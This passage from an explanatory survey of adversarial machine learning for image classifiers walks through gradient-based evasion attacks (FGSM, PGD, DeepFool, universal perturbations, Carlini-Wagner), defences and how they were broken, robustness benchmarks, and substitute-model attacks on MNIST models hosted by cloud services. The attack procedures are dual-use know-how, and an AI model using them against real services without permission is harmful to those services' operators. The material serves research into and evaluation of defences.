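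Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 pixels square, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. To change an image's label, an attacker has to turn the right half at least mid-grey, a change of about 0.5 per pixel, and at that point people can't tell which class the image belongs to. Linear behaviour with many inputs is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed.

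Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data. Two pixels are enough to show the idea. Suppose that the first pixel is 0.2 in every image of class A and 0.8 in every image of class B, and that the second pixel is always 0.5. The score

s = (x₁ − 0.5) + K(x₂ − 0.5)

separates the classes perfectly whatever the value of K, because the second bracket is always zero. But the ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary is 0.3/√(1 + K²). When K is 0 the distance is 0.3, and when K is 10 it is only 0.03. The tilt makes the classifier ten times easier to fool, and a test on ordinary images would not reveal it. In their experiments with linear SVMs, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so for deep networks the idea remains a plausible picture.

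Another way to test the linear explanation is to measure how linear deep networks are. Many are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend where two regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for computing every bend on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many bends, but there would be none if the explanation were literally true. In one comparison using normally trained networks, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction, though for about a quarter of the images it had no more. They also checked a weaker claim, that the gradient stays roughly the same from region to region. On average, it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%.

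An earlier finding by Carlini and Wagner seems to conflict with this. They drew lines from 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to adversarial examples made with their own attack. Along these lines, the logit of the target label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true because the gradient has an entry for every input, and these entries can change a lot while their combined effect along one line stays fairly steady. A correlation of 0.9 also allows for some curvature.

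A more practical test compares FGSM with an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted region, FGSM would already be the best possible attack and recomputing would gain nothing. Hummel and colleagues ran FGSM and a 20-step attack on the MNIST network from the first section. With ε = 0.02, the network's accuracy was 97.67% under FGSM and 97.58% under the 20-step attack. The corresponding accuracies were 84.62% and 75.14% with ε = 0.10, and 60.20% and 32.47% with ε = 0.15.

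For this network, the linear approximation is good close to the image and poor further out. It is enough to find many adversarial examples and to explain why noise is so much less effective. Why boundaries pass so close to ordinary images is a separate question. One later answer, discussed in "What makes an input adversarial", is that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data.

### Taking many small steps

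Since the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can take a small step, recompute it and step again. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The clip operation moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε, or left the valid range, back to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and took either 1.25ε or ε + 4 steps, whichever was fewer. Each step requires one gradient computation, so an ε of 8 requires 10 and an ε of 16 requires 20.

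On ImageNet, the basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM did for budgets below 48. FGSM caught up at very large budgets, but only because its changes were destroying the picture. Kurakin and colleagues also tested a targeted version, which pushes each image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, such as "airplane" for a dog. This version made the network mislabel most images even with fairly small budgets.

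Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random start and popularised the result as projected gradient descent (PGD), the name of a general method for optimisation within limits. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel of x, to get x₀.
2. **Gradient.** Compute g = ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) at the current image.
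3. **Step.** Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = xₜ + α · sign(g).
4. **Projection.** Return each pixel of x′ to the nearest value that is within ε of the original pixel and between 0 and 1. The result is xₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat operations 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If there is time, restart from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

For example, a pixel with an original value of 0.50 and a budget of 0.03 may range from 0.47 to 0.53. If it is at 0.525 and the gradient is positive, a step of 0.01 takes it to 0.535 and the projection returns it to 0.53. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and projects by shrinking δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than ε.

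The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues already alternated between taking a gradient step and returning to the permitted region. The random start matters because the loss has many local maxima, and an attack that always starts from the original image can get stuck at a poor one.

To see how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their losses were very similar and none was far above the rest. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. The experiments support this for the networks they tried but do not rule out isolated maxima that gradient methods rarely reach, as the paper acknowledges.

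Restarts can still matter for individual images. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had trained on PGD examples, a defence called adversarial training, with ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

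Testing this network only with FGSM would have given an error rate of 4.4% instead of 10.7%. A PGD result therefore means little without the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. Hummel and colleagues, for instance, took 20 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its random start. At their largest budget, 0.3, many pixels could not have reached the edge of the permitted region. This limit made little difference, because accuracy still fell to 0.41%, but against a more robust network the same settings could make the attack look weaker than it is.

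### Finding the nearest boundary

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and raise the loss. DeepFool looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that produces any wrong label, the same goal as an untargeted version of the L-BFGS attack. For a linear classifier with two labels, the shortest route to the boundary runs along the weights, and there is an exact formula:

δ = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

In the four-pixel example, s is 0.5 and ‖w‖₂² is 9, so δ is about (0.06, −0.11, 0, 0.11). Its length is about 0.17, the distance to the boundary found in the previous section.

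For a deep network, DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image and moves the image to the boundary of that approximation. If the network still assigns the original label, DeepFool repeats the step from the new point. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to each competing label as the gap between that label's logit and the original label's, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, and moves toward the nearest. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation.

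On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average DeepFool perturbation had 0.19% of the ℓ2 length of the image, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM 0.08. The size comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM isn't designed to keep ℓ2 length small and had to use a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. L-BFGS is a fairer comparison. On the CIFAR-10 network where L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per image, DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations in 1.1 seconds.

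Members of the same group then looked for a single perturbation that would work on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) start with no perturbation and go through a set of training images one by one. When the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, they use DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, add it, and shrink the total to fit the budget. Shrinking can undo earlier successes, so the method may need several passes through the images.

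A single perturbation computed from only 2,000 training images changed the labels of about half of ImageNet pictures, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey. The highest rate of changed labels was 93%, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022). A perturbation computed for one network, VGG-16, also fooled each of five other networks on at least 56% of images.

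A universal perturbation, which works on many different images, would be unsurprising for a linear classifier with two labels, because the FGSM perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights and is therefore the same for every image of a given class. A deep network has a different gradient at every image, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the decision boundaries near different images must still have directions in common. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and apply it to a new image without needing that image's gradient.

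### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem behind the L-BFGS attack, which is to find the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Carlini and Wagner's objective has the same structure as the L-BFGS problem, except that the constant c multiplies the term for the target label instead of the term for the size of the perturbation. A large c therefore favours reaching the target label over keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner found better choices for the function f in the target-label term, the way to keep pixels within their limits, and the value of c.

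They tried seven versions of f, and the best one used the logits:

f(x′) = max(max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ)

This is a margin loss, the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 7, f is 5, and the attack can reduce it by narrowing the gap. The gap becomes negative once the target is ahead. With κ = 0, f stops at zero, so after that the attack can improve only by shrinking δ. With κ = 3, f keeps falling until the target leads by 3. A larger κ gives a more confident mistake, which is more likely to transfer to other models but requires a larger perturbation.

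Loss functions based on probabilities did worse than the margin loss. At the original image, the target's probability is usually almost zero and hardly changes with small steps, so c has to be enormous before the image changes at all. Near the boundary, the probability starts to change quickly, and the same c then overwhelms the term that keeps δ small. For one such function, Carlini and Wagner needed an average c of about a million. With random target labels on MNIST, that function succeeded on 55% of images, while the margin loss succeeded on all of them. Cross-entropy, the loss in most earlier attacks, also succeeded on every image, but with about 25% more distortion.

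To keep the pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner used a change of variables. Instead of adjusting each pixel directly, they adjust an unrestricted number vᵢ and set the pixel to

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a vᵢ of 0 gives 0.5 and a vᵢ of 2 gives 0.98. The attacker can therefore use any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which builds up momentum over several steps and can work poorly if clipping resets the pixels between steps. In their tests with the margin loss, however, clipping the pixels after each step gave almost identical results, so the tanh substitution mattered much less than the choice of f.

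The attacker must still choose c. If it is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the first steps cross the boundary too quickly and the image ends up further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a larger value after a failure and a smaller one after a success. Their tests used 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each, or up to 200,000 gradients per image. This was more than they usually needed, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

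Carlini and Wagner adapt their ℓ2 attack to the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails. For ℓ∞, they penalise every change above a threshold and keep lowering the threshold. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because the optimiser alternates between two pixels whose changes are nearly equal.

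Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, averaging 0.32 to DeepFool's 0.91 on ImageNet and 0.17 to 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Their ℓ∞ attack had a smaller advantage over the basic iterative method. For random target labels on ImageNet, their attack always succeeded, with an average change of 0.006, while the iterative method succeeded 99% of the time with an average of 0.01. FGSM succeeded 2% of the time, even though Carlini and Wagner let it use any ε. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target label, the iterative method found slightly smaller changes than their attack did.

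Carlini and Wagner say that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one step out of 255, or about 0.004 of the pixel's range. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, but the average change was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01, or between two and three steps, for the least likely label. People would be unlikely to see even a change of 0.01.

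### Comparing the methods

All six methods in the table need white-box access to the model under attack or to a substitute.

| Method | Goal | Usual norm | Cost | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Raise the loss within a budget | ℓ∞ | One gradient | Weak, especially for targeted attacks |
| Basic iterative method | Raise the loss within a budget | ℓ∞ | About 5 to 20 gradients | Much stronger than FGSM |
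| PGD | Raise the loss within a budget, from random starts | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | Steps times restarts, from about ten gradients to thousands | Strong if well tuned |
| DeepFool | Find the smallest change that gives any wrong label | ℓ2 | About 4 to 10 times the running time of FGSM | Small changes, but not the smallest |
| Universal perturbation | Find one change that works on most images | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | High once, then almost nothing per image | Fools up to 93% of images |
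| Carlini-Wagner | Find the smallest change that gives a chosen label | ℓ2, with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions | Thousands of gradients or more | Usually the smallest changes of the six |

In 2026, PGD is the usual baseline for white-box tests, and FGSM is now used mainly as a quick first check. Hummel and colleagues use both in a study meant for teaching. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and the Minimum-Margin attack as successive refinements.

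AutoAttack (2020), a fixed set of four attacks, is the common standard for comparing robust accuracy between models. Because the set is fixed, researchers can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the nearest boundary as DeepFool does, and one uses only queries. Few evaluations now need the full Carlini-Wagner search, but researchers still use its margin loss. Gao and colleagues define the "most adversarial example" as the image within an ℓ∞ budget on which the highest-scoring wrong label beats the correct one by the largest margin. This definition combines PGD's limits with Carlini and Wagner's objective.

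## Defences and the attacks that tested them

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it by attacking the defended model and reporting how often it still gives the right label. From 2016 onward, stronger attacks overturned many of these reports, usually because the original test had been too weak.

### Robust accuracy

A claim that a model is robust is testable only if it specifies what the attacker knows, which norm measures the change to the input, and how large that change can be. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every permitted perturbation.

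Checking every perturbation is impossible in practice. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, versions to check. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still labels correctly. This count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The model is certainly not robust on the images where the attack succeeds, but a better attack might succeed on the others too.

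Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and PGD fools it on 30 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 60%. If another attack succeeds on 25 of the 90, including 10 that PGD missed, the bound falls to 50%, even though the other attack is weaker on its own. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it.

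The bound also depends on how well the attack suits the model. Mu and Lim (2025) warn in *Get Global Guarantees* that ranking models by their accuracy under one attack may not give their true order, especially if some of the models were trained against that attack.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence that seemed to stop evasion almost completely. It adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax formula:

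pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, at the same temperature.
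4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected defensive distillation to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They tested it against JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The defence hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. The table compares the success rates they reported for JSMA with those of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner published in August 2016. In every case the attacker had to make the network produce a chosen wrong label.

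| Attack | Images | Success without distillation | Success with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | MNIST | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| JSMA | CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| Carlini-Wagner (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) | MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |

JSMA failed because of numerical rounding. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the distilled network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. A lead of 5 for the top label becomes a lead of 500, and the runner-up's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and usually the gradient too. An attack that relies on the probabilities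 then has no gradient to follow.

Defensive distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published in July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits before the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The attacks they published in August did not need this correction because they use the logits directly.

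Distillation somewhat increased the size of the changes needed to fool a network. For random target labels on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation rose from 0.33 to 0.60 in ℓ2 and from 0.013 to 0.023 in ℓ∞, where the increase is from about 3 steps out of 255 to about 6. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems fair because people would have trouble seeing a change of either size.

### Gradient masking

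Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness for their defences without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues examined these defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the perturbation budget each paper had set.

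Some of the defences first pass the image through an operation that has no useful gradient. Suppose the four-pixel classifier from the first section begins by rounding each pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the image through the real defence but compute the gradient as if the rounding step left the pixels unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

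In the example, BPDA recovers the classifier's original gradient. FGSM with ε = 0.2 then moves the image from (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6). Rounding doesn't change these values, and the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5. If an operation changes the image too much to ignore, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of it. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps.

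Other defences alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs between runs. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Against one defence, which switched off random units in the network, averaging 10 gradients was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

Long chains of computation can also make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, tries to remove a perturbation by changing the image, one pixel value at a time, into one to which a generative model assigns higher probability. Its developers thought this computation was too long for an attack on the whole system to work, but attackers can use BPDA to avoid differentiating through it.

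For several defences, Athalye and colleagues compared their results with the original claims:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a row of on-off values) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
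| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Defense-GAN uses a generative network to clean up images, and Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect version of this defence would fail. The real version did better only because it cleaned up images imperfectly.

The developers could have detected some of these problems themselves. An attacker who knows the gradient should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. If a test shows the opposite, the gradient is probably misleading. An attack that may change the picture by any amount should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the developers' own white-box attack left 80% accuracy,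 but examples transferred from another model left only 67%. The developers of random resizing and padding had considered the stronger kind of attack that EOT performs, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

Only two of the nine defences did not depend on masked gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what its paper claimed.

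### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues express it as two nested problems:

choose θ to minimise the average over the training images of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ]

The inner problem is the evasion problem from the first section, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

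1. Run PGD on each image, using the current parameters.
2. Compute the parameter gradient on the altered images, with their correct labels.
3. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the second step, the program treats the perturbation as fixed, even though the parameters affect which perturbation is the worst. A theorem by John Danskin shows that this is valid if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

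Adversarial training requires a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and were not robust to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. A robust decision boundary must keep the whole permitted region around each image on the correct side, which can require a much more complicated shape than separating the images themselves.

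On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 out of 255 in each pixel value. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Accuracy was 64.2% against examples transferred from a separately trained copy. Mądry and colleagues called the network's robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Each training step also took roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary step, because it required seven gradients for the attack and one for the parameters.

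Robust models typically lose some ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet for changes of 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. About half of the comparisons used a related design because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

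Adversarial training is a defence rather than a training-time attack, because the developer alters the training images to strengthen the model.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing offers a proof that no attack will succeed with perturbations up to a certain ℓ2 size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

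Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation whose ℓ2 size is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With two labels, R equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-label case shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies A, and an attacker wants to shift the image by some δ so that most noisy copies get the label B. Of all the classifiers consistent with the 90%, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since 90% of the noisy copies fall on the A side, this boundary is 1.28σ from the image, and the attacker must move the image at least that far before half of the copies cross it. Every other classifier with the same 90% requires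 at least as large a shift in that direction.

With σ = 0.25, a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.32. A radius of 0.5 requires f to agree on 97.7% of the noisy copies. More noise increases the radius for a given majority, but it also makes the images harder to classify, as the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show:

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ2 radius | Images labelled correctly, with a guarantee at this radius |
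|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The percentages in the last column are lower bounds, so a better attack cannot reduce them. However, a certificate has a small chance of being false, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network and the method must estimate it from random samples. Drawing more samples can make this chance as small as desired.

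A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius. The label may be wrong, so the table counts only correctly labelled images. The guarantee also covers little under other norms. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only 0.5/388, or 0.0013, per value. That is a third of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, whereas the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is four steps.

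### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For defences without certificates, researchers needed a test that didn't depend on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to provide one in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They identified a poor step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common reasons for PGD's failures.

Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, starts with a large step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and continues from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

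They also designed a new loss that stays the same when a defence enlarges all the logits. For a correct label y, it is

−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 5 for the correct label, 2 for the runner-up and 1 for the next label, the loss is −3/4. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, as defensive distillation does, the loss is −300/400, which is still −3/4. The gradient therefore doesn't vanish, unlike the gradient of cross-entropy.

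Changing the loss reduced accuracy more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 models, PGD with momentum and its best fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new loss. The version with an adaptive step size left 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively.

AutoAttack runs adaptive PGD with each loss, then its two other attacks. The last one, Square Attack, doesn't need a gradient. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed.

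Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, though someone who knows how a particular defence works may still be able to design a better attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has used AutoAttack since 2020 to compare models. It also accepts results from attacks designed for individual models, and lists the lowest accuracy found. To keep the comparison reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for every input. These restrictions closely match the causes of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions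 also exclude any good defence that works in one of these ways.

### Robustness in 2026

The best model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, according to Bunzel's survey of July 2026. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can therefore still make it mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. In March 2021 the leading model had a robust accuracy of 66.56% and labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly. None of the CIFAR-10 models in the survey is more recent than 2024.

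Larger training runs account for part of the improvement. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a training run that used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set. It cites a scaling study in which Bartoldson and colleagues argue that more computing power alone is unlikely to bring adversarial training to human-level robustness, and that better training algorithms and network designs would also be necessary.

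Habibi and colleagues propose a network whose units behave like oscillators, each pulled towards the states of its neighbours. Before it learns the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It was trained without adversarial examples, yet it kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. The same network without the prediction stage kept 64.98%, and an ordinary network with the prediction stage kept almost none.

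The network starts each run in a random state, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random draws. They say the result is not directly comparable with the RobustBench leaderboard, so it does not count as a new record there. They also ran transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking. These checks were sensible, but randomised defences have looked strong before, and the result will be more convincing if other researchers try to break this design and fail.

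Even an accurate measure of average robustness can miss weak points. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They chose images that they expected to lie near a decision boundary, and gave each the wrong label to which a reference model assigned the highest probability. After adversarial training, they took the images for which the network had learned the wrong label and looked for a perturbation that would restore the correct one. With perturbations limited to 8/255, they succeeded for 91.10% of these images, whereas an ordinary targeted attack on the same network succeeded for 36.82% of correctly labelled images.

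The 91.10% is not an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed, because Jung and Szyller selected unusually vulnerable images and the network had probably learned from similar, correctly labelled images that the original label was right. But their audit does show that robustness can vary greatly between inputs, and a single figure for robust accuracy doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack.

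## Attacks on online services without access to the model

A company that offers image recognition over the internet keeps its model on its own servers. Customers submit a picture and get back a probability for every label, scores for a few labels, or just one label. An attacker with only this access cannot compute the input gradient, but can make adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on transfer, estimate the gradient from the returned scores, or search for a misclassified image using labels alone.

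### Training a substitute

Szegedy and colleagues had shown that adversarial examples can fool networks they weren't made for, so an attacker can make them using a substitute network. Training a substitute normally takes a large set of labelled data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) avoided the need for one by generating most of the training images themselves and using the target network to label them.

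Their first target was a model hosted by MetaMind, a service that trained classifiers automatically. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They couldn't see its design, parameters or training algorithm, and it returned only a label for each query. The attack then went as follows:

1. Collect a few seed images. One set contained 150 MNIST test images, and another contained 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad.
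2. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
4. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the recorded label. Move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and add the result to the collection as a new image.
5. Repeat from operation 2, submitting only the new images.

If the substitute were the four-pixel classifier from the first section, the image (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4) with the label A would produce the new image (0.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3). The new images lie in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, so the target's labels for them help correct the substitute's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing the queries by adding random noise, but substitutes trained that way did not learn the task.

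Each round doubles the collection, so after six rounds 100 seed images become 6,400 and 150 become 9,600. The final substitutes were mediocre classifiers. The one trained from the hand-drawn set reached 67.00% accuracy on MNIST, and the one trained from the MNIST set reached 81.20%. Papernot and colleagues then ran FGSM on the substitutes with ε = 0.3 and submitted the altered digits to MetaMind. Its model misclassified 78.72% of the digits made with the first substitute and 84.24% of those made with the second.

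They repeated the attack on models trained by Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, starting from 100 MNIST test images. This time they compared two kinds of substitute, a deep network and logistic regression, which is a classifier with no hidden layer. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service's model misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
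|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The refinements were to reverse the direction of the 0.1 step periodically and, after three rounds, to extend only 400 randomly chosen images per round. That gives 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why the logistic substitute did so well with 800 queries.

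These results show that hiding a model's parameters does not protect it. They are weaker evidence about commercial products, because the researchers had trained all three models on MNIST through their own accounts. The changes to the images were also visible at ε = 0.3, and the Amazon and Google models misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits.

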